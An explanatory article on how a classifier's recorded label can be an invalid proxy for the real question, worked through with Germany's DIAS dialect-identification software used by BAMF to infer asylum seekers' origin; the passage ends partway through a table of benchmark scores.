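# When a classifier's target label is an invalid proxy for the question asked: dialect, nationality and persecution risk

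## What does it mean for a label to stand in for the real question?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories, such as emails into junk and not junk. Most classifiers learn from recorded examples, so they can learn only categories that somebody has recorded. The people who use a classifier often want to know something else. A hospital wants to find the patients who most need care, but its files show what each patient cost. An immigration authority wants to know whether a person would face persecution after returning home, but it has a recording of that person's voice. The recorded category then serves as a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of an unmeasured one. When the proxy is a poor substitute, a classifier can predict it almost perfectly and still give wrong answers to the question people are asking.

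Language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO) is a clear example of this problem. Governments use it when asylum seekers arrive without documents, to judge from their speech where they come from. UK Visas and Immigration's *Language analysis* (2013), guidance last updated in October 2025, covers cases in which a person's nationality is in dispute. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses software called DIAS to assign a recording to a dialect region, but the office has to decide about nationality and, ultimately, protection.

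### What a test score measures

*Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2017) describes classification as assigning objects to classes based on measurements, using a rule the program learns from examples. The measurements are the inputs, written X. The class on record for each example is the target label, written Y. For a dialect classifier, X would be numbers that describe the sound of a recording, and Y would be the dialect region on file for it. During training, the program typically guesses Y for each example, compares the guess with the record, and adjusts its internal numbers to bring the next guess closer.

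A program with enough internal numbers can simply memorise its examples, so good results on them prove little. Developers therefore hold some examples back. The textbook chapter Inferential Thinking's *The Accuracy of the Classifier* gives a half-and-half split as its illustration: the program learns from one half, and its accuracy is the share of the other half that it gets right. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the test error of a classifier f on n held-out examples as

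(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is a penalty for any mismatch between the prediction and the label. If the penalty is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the test error is one minus the accuracy. This number is a good estimate of the error on fresh cases under three conditions: the test examples played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from the same population as the fresh cases, and there are enough of them. But "error" still means disagreement with Y, however well a test meets the conditions.

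Let Y* stand for the decision variable, which is what the decision-maker needs to know. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation for cases such as medical need (Y*), where the data include only the cost of care (Y). Y* cannot appear in the formula above because nobody recorded it. If it had been recorded, the developers would presumably have trained on it.

Guerdan and colleagues divide the making of a decision tool into two steps: measurement, which means deciding how the recorded data relate to Y*, and prediction, which means training a program to reproduce the result. Held-out examples can test only the prediction step, because they contain no Y* to check the measurement against. Developers who train on Y and report the score as an answer to the real question are assuming that Y and Y* are the same, even if they never considered measurement. The paper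 lists five published methods for combining human and machine judgement that rely on this assumption.

Sometimes the assumption is harmless. In MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, the label is nearly always the digit the writer meant, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it. But when the label Y often differs from the real target Y*, a classifier that reproduces Y perfectly is still wrong about Y* exactly as often as Y is. Coston (2026) warns in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that an algorithm can therefore pass standard evaluation when it is accurate for the proxy but invalid for the target.

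### Bad predictions, wrong records and records of something else

A classifier's wrong answer may be the fault of the classifier itself. For example, a junk filter might throw out an email from a friend even though everyone agrees what junk is and the training examples were labeled correctly. Errors like this lower the classifier's test score, and more examples or a better model will usually help.

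Random recording errors are a different problem from an invalid proxy. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. The ruler may tilt, its marks may be coarse, or the person using it may misread it. Each reading is the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings converges on h. Similarly, a clerk recording labels for a training set may occasionally tick the wrong box. These mistakes have no pattern for a program to learn, and with enough examples the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

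A label can also accurately record something other than what the question asks about. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of using income to measure socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic standing relative to others. An artist with a fortune in the bank and little income would be rated too low. Rechecking the income figure would not fix this, because the figure may be exactly right.

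In practice, the best way to tell a wrong record from an invalid label is to see whether checking the data can fix the problem. Wrong records can be found and corrected, and the tools for this are now good. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines where each example would change a trained network. The changes from a wrongly labelled picture resemble those from its true class, even after the network has learned to repeat the wrong label. On a set of images with very unreliable human labels, the method gave a wrong label a higher suspicion score than a right one in 94 to 96% of random pairs, and retraining without the suspects raised test accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. This depends on the true class being one of the available categories. If a recording has the correct dialect label, such an audit would find no error, whatever the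 speaker's nationality.

Real recording errors often don't average out as the ruler's do. Jacobs and Wallach note that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so even the average of a million profiles would be too high. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find suspect labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Most of the errors were systematic, with one class regularly mistaken for another. On the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the original labels better than smaller models did and matched the corrected labels worse.

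Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found a more extreme case in a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents. The original release had no written criteria for its categories, and by criteria written later, about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. Yet the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. If the wrong labels were random, a model that always named the true category would match about 89.5% of the labels, and no model could do much better. So the leading models must be reproducing many of the errors. Duplicates probably help them, since 35.2% of the test documents have a near-copy in the training set.

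This kind of systematic error does not shrink as data accumulate. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proves this for a simple model in which half the labels are correct and the rest carry a small error tied to an irrelevant input. As examples are added, the fitted model converges to the correct weights plus a fixed offset. Only a growing stock of clean labels removes the offset. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) similarly shows that in linear regression, if a proxy's error depends on the inputs, the estimates are biased and do not converge on the truth. An invalid label usually behaves the same way, but clean labels of the right kind may not exist. A tape measure could correct the dating profiles, but measuring income more accurately would not make it a measure of social standing.

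A model's test score can improve while its predictions of the real outcome get worse. Suppose a court wants to know the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime (Y*), and a developer trains a model on new arrests (Y). Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel simulated this case in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), using two models. The first used only past arrests as input, and the second also used the level of policing in the defendant's neighbourhood. The second model predicted arrests better, but it predicted crime worse whenever neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour.

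If two people have the same arrest record but one lives under heavy policing, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. The same person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding information about the neighbourhood therefore makes the tool better at predicting arrest and worse at predicting crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that independent random noise does not have this effect. If the label Y is the true outcome Y* plus such noise, an input that helps to predict Y will in general help to predict Y* too. A developer can therefore use the test score to choose inputs when the label is only noisy, but doing so with an invalid label can make the tool worse while the score improves.

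### Construct, reliability and validity

Social scientists use the term "construct" for a property that nobody can observe directly and that has to be inferred from measurements, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. They have worked with such properties for much longer than computer scientists have, and their terms are useful here.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree, whether or not they measure the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching hardly changes that much in a year, so the scores were unreliable. A program that gives the same output each time it runs on the same recording is perfectly repeatable, but that doesn't show that the output answers the question.

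Validity is the degree to which a measure supports the conclusion drawn from it, whereas accuracy is how well predictions match labels. Because validity depends on the conclusion, the same measure can be valid for one purpose and poor for another, as income is when used to set a tax bill or to judge an artist's place in society. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's logical formulation, a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. Those assumptions need their own evidence, which measurement theory has ways of sorting and weighing.

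Developers may settle for a weak label because validity is only one of their concerns. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. The data scientists mostly had to use existing data, and they weighed a label's validity against its simplicity, its predictability, the resources it would require and whether it would carry over to other settings. When a candidate label proved too hard to predict, some swapped it for another. This is often sensible, but it means a high accuracy score may partly reflect the choice of a label that was easy to predict.

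Y* can be hard to record for different reasons. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that are unobservable in principle, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that could be measured if not for practical barriers, such as detailed health needs. Asylum decisions involve both kinds. Nationality is a legal status that a state can usually confirm if it is willing and has the papers. The risk of persecution concerns what would happen to an applicant after a return that the decision may prevent.

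### From speech to persecution risk

Between the recording and the decision lies a chain of five items:

speech → dialect region → place of socialisation → nationality (or former habitual residence) → risk of persecution

The middle term, place of socialisation, comes from linguists. The Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004) define it as the place or places where a speaker learned how to be a member of a local society. The last two terms come from refugee law. Under a European Union (2024) regulation that has applied since 12 June 2026, a refugee is someone outside their country of nationality who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who for that reason cannot or will not turn to that country for protection. For a stateless person,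 whom no state considers its national under its own law, the country of former habitual residence replaces the country of nationality.

Each arrow stands for an inference:

- From speech to dialect region, an analyst or a program infers from features of a recording which regional variety the person is speaking.
- From dialect region to place of socialisation, the inference is that the person acquired this variety by growing up or living among its speakers in that region.
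- From place of socialisation to nationality, the inference is that the person is a national of the state where this socialisation took place or, if stateless, used to live there.
- From nationality or former residence to risk of persecution, the inference is that this particular person would have a well-founded fear of persecution in that country.

For a dialect classifier, the label Y is the dialect region. The real question, Y*, depends on the decision. It is nationality when officials are checking a claimed origin, and the risk of persecution when they are deciding on protection. A test on held-out recordings with dialect labels only measures how well the classifier infers dialect region from speech. Evidence for inferring nationality or persecution risk from dialect region has to come from outside the recordings, from knowledge of migration, citizenship law and conditions in the country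 concerned.

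## What does Germany's dialect software predict, and how is it used?

DIAS, short for *Dialektidentifizierungsassistent* ("dialect identification assistant"), compares a recording of an asylum seeker's speech with statistical models of several dialects and gives a percentage for each. BAMF introduced it in 2017. Germany was still the only country running such a system in June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026).

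Associated Press' *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017) reported German officials' concern that people from other Arab countries were claiming to be Syrian to improve their chances of staying. Officials had commissioned 1,405 language analyses in 2016, up from 431 the year before. Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin* also mentions the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian. BAMF wanted to check claims of nationality early and quickly, and it chose a program that classifies dialects.

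### From the telephone to the case file

BAMF staff normally run the test when a person lodges an asylum application. They use it for people over 14 who have no identity documents, or whose documents look forged or illegally obtained. *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) adds that staff skip the test if the European visa database has an entry for the person, because BAMF accepts that as proof of identity.

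A staff tutorial, BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), sets out the steps:

1. The staff member enters the applicant's file number and personal number, and the system checks that they belong together.
2. The staff member enters the number of an office telephone, and the system calls it.
3. After a recorded introduction and a tone, the staff member hands the receiver to the applicant, who speaks for at least two minutes. An interpreter passes on the instructions.
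4. The staff member ends the recording with the hash key and waits while the program processes it.
5. The result appears on the screen with measures of recording quality, such as the net length of speech and the ratio of speech to noise. If these are insufficient, the staff member should repeat the recording.
6. The staff member sends the report to the electronic case file with a click.

Applicants usually spend two to three minutes describing a picture in their mother tongue, as fluently and in as much detail as they can. According to *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a statement by the German refugee rights organisation PRO ASYL, BAMF has refused to release the pictures because applicants might adapt what they say and cheat the system. A description of a picture contains no facts about where the speaker grew up or why they left, so the program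 can analyse only how they speak.

### How the program arrives at its percentages

For each dialect, BAMF has a statistical model built from recordings of that dialect. Licensed software called Nuance Speech Suite measures how closely the applicant's recording resembles each model. Verfassungsblog lists three techniques:

- I-vector analysis turns the sound of a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, which describes how it differs from average speech.
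- Phoneme statistics describe how often the different speech sounds of a language occur in the recording.
- Syntactic analysis looks at how the speaker puts words together.

The federal government described the training data in Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, an answer from August 2022 to questions by members of parliament from the Left party. Most of the recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation at the University of Pennsylvania that supplies language data to researchers. BAMF bought a small share through Clickworker, a company that pays people online for small tasks, and added anonymised Arabic recordings of its own. The answer gives these numbers:

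| Label | Training recordings, 2022 | Dialect accuracy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 | about 85% for the five Arabic groups together |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 | |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 | |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 | |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 | |
| Farsi | 1,759 | 73.07% for Farsi and Dari together |
| Dari | 614 | |
| Pashto (until April 2023) | 5,404 | 77.7% |

Dialect accuracy here is the share of test recordings whose dialect the software labels correctly. The members of parliament had asked for error rates for each dialect, but the government gave a single figure for Arabic. That figure could hide low accuracy on some dialects, since about half of the Arabic recordings are Levantine and only about a sixth as many are Iraqi.

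BAMF added Farsi, Dari and Pashto at the end of July 2022. Mark Liberman, the linguist who heads the Linguistic Data Consortium, called the distinction between the three "probably pretty much hopeless" in AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*. BAMF dropped Pashto in April 2023, although Pashto had scored higher than the other two and had almost nine times as many training recordings as Dari. The seven remaining labels are the five Arabic groups, Dari and Farsi. If a recording fits none of them, the report gives "other language" or "other dialect".

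The software also has background models for 19 other languages, from Bulgarian to Vietnamese, which help it separate the target dialects from other speech. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, quotes Nicolas Chevreux, an asylum adviser with mostly Afghan clients, who has seen Vietnamese turn up in the analyses. The Vietnamese background model probably happened to fit part of a recording.

A typical report might give 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. These percentages only compare the recording with the dialect models, and none of the labels is a country, so the 85% is not the probability that the speaker comes from a Gulf state. To get from the dialect to a country, somebody has to consider where people speak it, which the software does not do.

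Establishing where someone comes from by their dialect can also be impossible. According to Mrkaja, a BAMF decision-maker told the sociologist Stephan Scheel that the test cannot establish whether somebody really comes from Daraa, a Syrian city near the border with Jordan, because of the dialect people speak in the border area.

### What the official figures count

The federal government (Bundesregierung) gave later figures in a November 2023 answer to parliament, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Riemer and colleagues give the most recent figures, for the first half of 2024.

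| Period | Uses of DIAS | Reports that did not support the applicant's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% |
| First half of 2023 | 22,947 | 19% |
| First half of 2024 | 2,431 | 9% |

The new languages probably account for much of the rise in 2022, since BAMF had used DIAS only 7,808 times in the first half of that year. Recorded use then fell by almost 90% between the first halves of 2023 and 2024. First-time asylum applications fell by only 30.2% from 2023 to 2024, so BAMF must have been testing a much smaller share of applicants, or counting differently.

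The last column comes from entries that staff make by hand, and the government warns that these are of limited reliability. A report supports an applicant's claim when the dialect fits the country the applicant named, so the share of supporting reports does not by itself measure accuracy. Riemer and colleagues nevertheless write that the reports became more accurate in 2024 because 91% supported the applicants' claims. The share can rise because the software got better, because fewer people gave a false origin, or because BAMF tested more people from countries where the dialect labels fit well. When a report does not support a claim, the applicant may be lying, the program may have picked the wrong dialect, or the applicant may be telling the truth but speak differently from what the officer expected.

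The results seem to depend heavily on the applicant's country. In the first half of 2022, according to the German government, the reports failed to support the claimed origin of 3.0% of Moroccans, 4.2% of Algerians, 29.3% of Syrians, 70.6% of Sudanese and 72.2% of Yemenis. The Yemeni share had been 8.7% the year before, and false claims are unlikely to have become eight times as common among Yemenis within months. None of the five Arabic labels is specifically Yemeni or Sudanese, so the outcome for these applicants may depend largely on which label an officer expects to see.

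These percentages may be based on very few cases, though. In 2021, stateless people made up 0.7% of uses, or about 105 people, yet the government withheld their result because it was based on fewer than ten cases. The Yemeni and Sudanese percentages for 2022 would fit 13 of 18 cases and 12 of 17, respectively. Percentages based on so few cases are a reason to investigate, but little more.

### Why the government says there is no error rate

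The government put the software's accuracy in recognising Arabic dialects at about 80% from 2017 to 2020, about 85% in 2022 after the first retraining, and about 87% in 2023 after another. In 2026 BAMF told Verfassungsblog that the figure was "up to 85%". That may be a best result and the earlier figures averages, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse. But BAMF last checked the training data properly in 2023.

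In 2023 the members of parliament asked in how many of that period's cases the software had given faulty or incorrect results. The federal government replied with the dialect accuracy from its overall tests and added that an "error rate" in the sense of the question did not exist. It explained that the results were only an indication of origin for officers to consider at the interview. It had given much the same answer the year before.

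To count mistakes among real applicants, BAMF would need to check the reports against the truth about those applicants from another source. The government had only test recordings labelled by dialect, so it could report an error for Y, the dialect region, but not for Y*, the applicant's nationality.

BAMF compares the dialect estimated in a report with the origin an applicant claims, and that comparison can be wrong. In a 2022 answer, the German government argued that the results can neither confirm nor refute what applicants tell officials about their origin. This has some logic, since a report that only estimates a dialect makes no claim about nationality and so cannot be wrong about it. But the same answer gives the number of reports that supported applicants' statements about their identity and the number that did not, and those figures depend on comparing dialect with claimed origin.

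BAMF could probably measure this error for applicants who hand in a passport later, a group mentioned in a note in the 2022 answer. Comparing their DIAS reports with their passports would give an error rate for nationality, although these applicants may differ from those who never produce a passport.

Critics often mistakenly treat the software's dialect errors as errors about nationality. Manzotti infers from the accuracy figures that the software gives a wrong result for around 20% of the people tested. This assumes that the software is as accurate for applicants speaking into an office telephone as it was on the test recordings, which nobody outside BAMF can check. The 20% also leaves out people whose dialect the software identifies correctly but whose nationality an officer then gets wrong, such as a Syrian who grew up in Egypt.

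### One indication among several

BAMF's main defence of DIAS is that it never decides a case. Riemer and colleagues report that BAMF's internal guidelines forbid officers to grant or refuse protection based on a DIAS result alone and require them to weigh it with all the other information. An internal BAMF directive requires officers to raise any contradiction at the interview and let the applicant explain it. If serious doubts about nationality remain, BAMF can in exceptional cases commission a separate language report, for which the applicant makes a new recording.

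Used like this, even a weak clue can prompt a useful question without harming the applicant. Suppose an applicant says she is from Aleppo, but the report lists her dialect as Gulf Arabic. The officer asks about it, and she explains that her family moved to Kuwait when she was four.

Manzotti replies that the report very likely prejudices the interviewer, who receives it before the applicant has given any testimony and uses it to prepare the questions. There is also no clear guidance on how much weight a report should carry, so individual officers decide. When Verfassungsblog asked, BAMF could not say precisely how officers weigh the report in the final decision. BAMF also does not specifically train staff about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Mrkaja likewise found that the training documents made public so far contain no rules for interpreting the results.

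The other indications may not help much either. BAMF has a second program that estimates where a person might come from based on the spelling of their Arabic name. In the first half of 2023 it gave no indication, or none that staff could verify, in 49% of cases, according to the Bundesregierung. Mrkaja reports that the analysis of applicants' phones produced nothing usable in 73% of cases over the same period. DIAS always returns percentages, so for a person without papers, the "one indication among many" may be the only one on file besides their own word.

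Applicants can use their right to reply to dispute a report's conclusion, but PRO ASYL objects that they cannot find out how the program reached it, which makes the conclusion hard to rebut. Someone from Aleppo who has never lived in the Gulf has no obvious way to explain a Gulf Arabic result. The courts are unlikely to clarify the matter soon, because no case about DIAS was pending in June 2026.

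How much harm this does depends on how often a report changes an officer's mind. The guidelines don't show how often that happens, because they describe only what officers should do. No one can check BAMF's claim that DIAS plays a minor part until BAMF records how much weight officers actually give the reports.

### An evaluation without a publication

By the end of 2021, BAMF had spent about €3.8 million on DIAS, and the government was still preparing to involve a German university in the scientific assessment of the software. TH Nürnberg, a technical university, carried out an external evaluation in 2024. As of June 2026, BAMF had not published the white paper with the results, and Verfassungsblog found no publication date.

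One result is public. Tobias Bocklet of TH Nürnberg, who has worked with the project since late 2023, told a BAMF event in June 2024 that DIAS assigns dialects correctly in 86% of cases, compared with almost 77% for human experts, Mrkaja reports. This favours the software if the comparison was fair, but readers cannot judge that without knowing who the experts were, which recordings they heard and how much time they had. Both scores measure accuracy in naming dialects, not nationalities.

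Liberman, whose consortium supplied most of the training data, told Mrkaja that he would be sceptical of any claim to sort people into well-defined dialects and would demand a well-documented quantitative evaluation. He added that many people speak and mix several varieties.

Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), a draft law from the interior ministry dated 25 June 2026, would allow migration authorities to train and test AI systems on applicants' personal data. The draft describes testing as checking a system's performance, robustness and ability to generalise on data it has not seen, and adds that developers should look for bias. Access to applicants' files could also let BAMF compare DIAS reports with confirmed nationalities.

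### A shared European tool

In 2022, Germany was discussing and testing cooperation on language analysis with Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Lithuania, Greece, Switzerland and the Netherlands, according to its government. BAMF demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland but did not let other countries use it.

In its 2023 strategy on digital innovation, the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), which supports national asylum authorities, proposed a common platform for identifying applicants' countries of origin through language. An AI tool would make the first assessment, and a pool of human analysts would provide a second line of assessment. The agency gave itself ten years. It plans to start with common standards and procedures, then build the tool once the EU has adjusted the agency's mandate. In November 2024, Manzotti found that the strategy was still the only official public document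 on the project. As of June 2026, no shared tool was in use, and Germany was still the only country operating such software.

Manzotti expects the European tool to draw heavily on DIAS, which the agency praises in its strategy as fast and reliable. This is plausible, though the agency has not published a design. Manzotti also expects border authorities to use the tool during the screening that new EU rules require before entry. The rules do not mention language analysis, but they let officials establish nationality from information "obtained from the applicant", which could include a speech sample.

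This would give a dialect label more influence than it has in Germany. Officials record a nationality during screening, and applicants from countries for which only a small share of asylum decisions grant protection then go into a border procedure with fewer safeguards. The label could therefore help determine how carefully an authority examines an applicant's fear of persecution. Border screening must finish within seven days. Applicants who think officials have recorded the wrong nationality can have their objection noted on the form, but the screening continues.

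## Is a dialect region a well-defined label?

Speech usually changes gradually from place to place. People in neighbouring villages understand each other easily, but small differences add up until people at opposite ends of a chain of villages can hardly follow each other. Linguists call this a dialect continuum. The standard languages taught at school partly hide it. According to AlgorithmWatch, before Europe had national languages, people became harder to understand about 100 km from home.

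Spoken Arabic varies in this way from Mauritania to Oman. Arabic speakers also share Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news broadcasts and official documents, and many switch between it and their own dialect. A dialect classifier has to divide all this speech into a few classes. It can therefore give different labels to people on either side of a dividing line who sound almost identical, and the same label to people from opposite ends of a region who sound quite different.

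Arabic dialects also have no standard grouping, as Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) note in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*. Some researchers use five or six regions, while others use more than 20 countries or more than 100 cities and provinces. *Arab Voices* (2026) describes the groupings in earlier work as inconsistent.

The right label for a Yemeni speaker, for example, depends on the scheme. Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2023), in *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification*, counted Yemeni and Iraqi speech as Gulf Arabic and Sudanese speech as Egyptian. Keleg and colleagues put Yemen in its own region, the Gulf of Aden, but found only 11 sentences in their data that were valid only there. BAMF treats Iraqi as a separate dialect and has no label for Yemen.

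### Farsi, Dari and Pashto

Mark Liberman has doubts about separating Iranian Persian (Farsi), Dari and Pashto because, as he told AlgorithmWatch, there is no well-defined difference between a language and a dialect. He also understands Dari and Pashto to be less firmly standardised than European national languages, though he stressed that he is not an expert on Persian languages.

He seems to be right about Farsi and Dari. Dari is the official Afghan name for the language known elsewhere as Farsi or Persian, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Languages as a Key to Understanding Afghanistan's Cultures*. MULOSIGE, a research project at SOAS, recounts that the Afghan historian Mir Mohammad Sediq Farhang thought the name was a political compromise. Some Pashtun politicians wanted Pashto as the only official language and accepted Persian under a name that set it apart from Iran's.

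Liberman's organisation, the Linguistic Data Consortium, has tested how well native speakers can tell Farsi from Dari. *New Resources for Recognition of Confusable Linguistic Varieties* (Strassel, Walker and colleagues, 2012) describes a collection of telephone and broadcast speech in 24 languages and dialects. Farsi speakers accepted 14 of 18 Dari clips as Farsi, but Dari speakers accepted only 1 of 307 Farsi clips as Dari. Eighteen clips is a small sample, but the result suggests that a clip's label can depend on whom the researchers ask. It can also depend on what they tell the listeners beforehand, because Dari speakers often call their language Farsi. The consortium had to explain to its recruits that it was using the names for two different varieties.

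Pashto, by contrast, is a separate language, and Strassel and colleagues rated it as unlikely to be confused with any other language on their list. The consortium had filed many Dari broadcast clips as Pashto, but this was an ordinary recording error, which the listeners noticed and the consortium corrected. BAMF has since dropped Pashto and kept Farsi and Dari, which are harder to tell apart.

### Where the labels come from

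The most careful way to label a recording is to ask people who speak the dialect. For its telephone collection, the consortium recruited native speakers to call people they knew, and cut clips of about 30 seconds from the other person's side of the call. A different native speaker then listened to each clip and judged, yes or no, whether all of it was in the expected variety.

Strassel and colleagues report that when two listeners judged the same clip, they agreed 85.37% of the time for Maghrebi Arabic and 92.31% for Iraqi, compared with close to 100% for most of the other languages. The consortium left out clips on which listeners disagreed, which made the dataset cleaner but removed some of the ambiguous speech that a program will have to classify in use. Most clips had only one listener, so other ambiguous clips probably stayed in, labeled as if they were unambiguous.

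A listener's label records that the listener recognised the speech as their own variety. Keleg and Magdy (2023) point out in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* that annotators tend to label too much as their own dialect, often without realising that people elsewhere say the same thing. If most annotators come from one country, that country's label will be too common.

Labelling speech by ear is slow, so the largest datasets use a shortcut. ADI-17, a standard collection of about 3,000 hours of YouTube speech, has labels for 17 countries. *Transformer-based Arabic Dialect Identification* (2020) reports that these labels come from the country of the YouTube channel, and that people checked only the 57 hours set aside for development and testing. An unchecked label records where the channel is based, so if a Moroccan channel interviews an Algerian or broadcasts the news in Modern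 Standard Arabic, those clips still count as Moroccan.

Sullivan and colleagues looked at how often such labels are wrong. They searched YouTube for the names of 319 Arab cities, labelled each clip with the video's country, and ran a dialect classifier on the clips. For four of the dialects, a native speaker then listened to a random sample of clips for which the classifier and the label disagreed. In 74.71% of them, the speech did not belong to the labelled country. The classifier named the right dialect for only 11.49% of those mislabelled clips. The error rate for the whole collection must be lower, because the sample included only clips with a disagreement, but these made up about 73% of all the Arabic clips.

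Datasets of written Arabic often label dialect by the author's location. In *Arabic Dialect Identification in the Wild*, Abdelali, Mubarak and colleagues (2020) assigned Twitter users to 18 countries based on their account descriptions, and found that 91.5% of the labels in a random sample of tweets were accurate. Other researchers have used the place from which a person tweeted for ten consecutive months. These labels record where people live or say they belong. Keleg and Magdy give the example of an Egyptian living in Kuwait, whose tweets would be labelled Kuwaiti.

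Researchers knowingly simplify when they equate a dialect with a country or a larger region. *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (Elleuch, Saidi and colleagues, 2025) calls this "a common working assumption". A rough label is often good enough for choosing a speech recognition model, where a wrong label only makes the transcript worse.

### Sentences with several right answers

Even a careful annotator will have trouble labeling a sentence that belongs to more than one dialect. In one collection of parallel translations, "Where is the station?" has the same translation for 12 countries, from Tunisia to Oman. Most datasets allow only one label per sentence, so a program that names any of the other 11 countries is marked wrong.

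Keleg and Magdy measured how much this matters. They trained a program to assign tweets to 18 countries, and it matched the label 50.74% of the time. They then showed its apparent errors to native speakers of seven dialects and asked whether each sentence was valid in the dialect the program had chosen. Of 490 apparent errors, 325, or about 66%, were valid. The share varied a lot by dialect: 97 of 132 for Saudi Arabic, but only 17 of 42 for Algerian. Counting these answers as correct raised the program's average F1 score for the seven dialects from 0.56 to 0.72. (An F1 score falls both when a program misses examples of a dialect and when it applies that label to something else.)

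They also worked out the best accuracy that any program could expect on such a dataset. If a sentence is valid in n dialects and its label is effectively a random choice among them, a program has a 1 in n chance of matching it. The highest expected accuracy is therefore

P₁ + P₂/2 + P₃/3 + … + P_N/N

where Pₙ is the percentage of sentences valid in exactly n dialects and N is the number of dialects. If 40% of sentences are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, the ceiling is 60 + 40/2 = 80%.

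The problem remains when broad regions replace countries. Keleg and colleagues had 33 people from 11 countries judge 978 dialect sentences from Twitter. They grouped the countries into five regions and found that 56% of the sentences were valid in more than one region and 12% in all five. By the formula above, the maximum accuracy of a program that has to pick one region would be between 58% and 69%.

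These studies used written sentences, but speech contains more clues, because two people may write a sentence identically and pronounce it very differently. In the consortium's telephone collection, Iraqi listeners accepted only 5 of 108 Levantine clips as Iraqi, and listeners from the Levant accepted only 1 of 120 Maghrebi clips as their own. Regions that are far apart therefore seem to be real and recognisable categories in half a minute of casual conversation. But the collection had no Gulf or Egyptian recordings, so it can't show how well listeners separate Gulf from Levantine Arabic, the pair that an early classifier of broadcast speech confused most.

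Formal speech is probably harder to place. Keleg and colleagues found that the further a sentence departs from Modern Standard Arabic, the fewer dialects it tends to be valid in (a correlation of −0.52). Sentence length had only a weak correlation with the number of dialects (−0.28). People may well speak more formally to an official than to a friend. Ali, Dehak and colleagues (2015) found in *Automatic Dialect Detection in Arabic Broadcast Speech* that 53% of broadcast segments from presumed Gulf speakers were in Modern Standard Arabic, which is not one of DIAS's labels.

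One solution is to let each example have several labels. The 2024 edition of NADI, an annual contest in identifying Arabic dialects, did this for written Arabic (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024, *NADI 2024*). The contest moved to speech in 2025 and went back to one label per clip. DIAS reports a percentage for each dialect, which is more informative than a single label but still ambiguous. An even split between Gulf and Levantine could mean that the speech is normal in both regions, that the speaker mixes the two dialects, or that the program cannot distinguish them.

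### Familiar and unfamiliar recordings

In 2015, Ali and colleagues sorted broadcast speech into five classes with 60.2% accuracy. Programs can now score far higher with many more classes when the test recordings resemble the training data, but their scores drop sharply on other recordings.

| Program | Score on data similar to the training data | Score on a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Best ADI-20 model, 2025 | 94.83 (F1) | 62.74 (F1), television dramas |
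| NADI 2025 winner | 98.08% | 79.83%, official test |
| NADI 2026 baseline | 81.19% | 28.70%, newly collected speech |
| NADI 2026 best entry | not given | 56.15%, newly collected speech |

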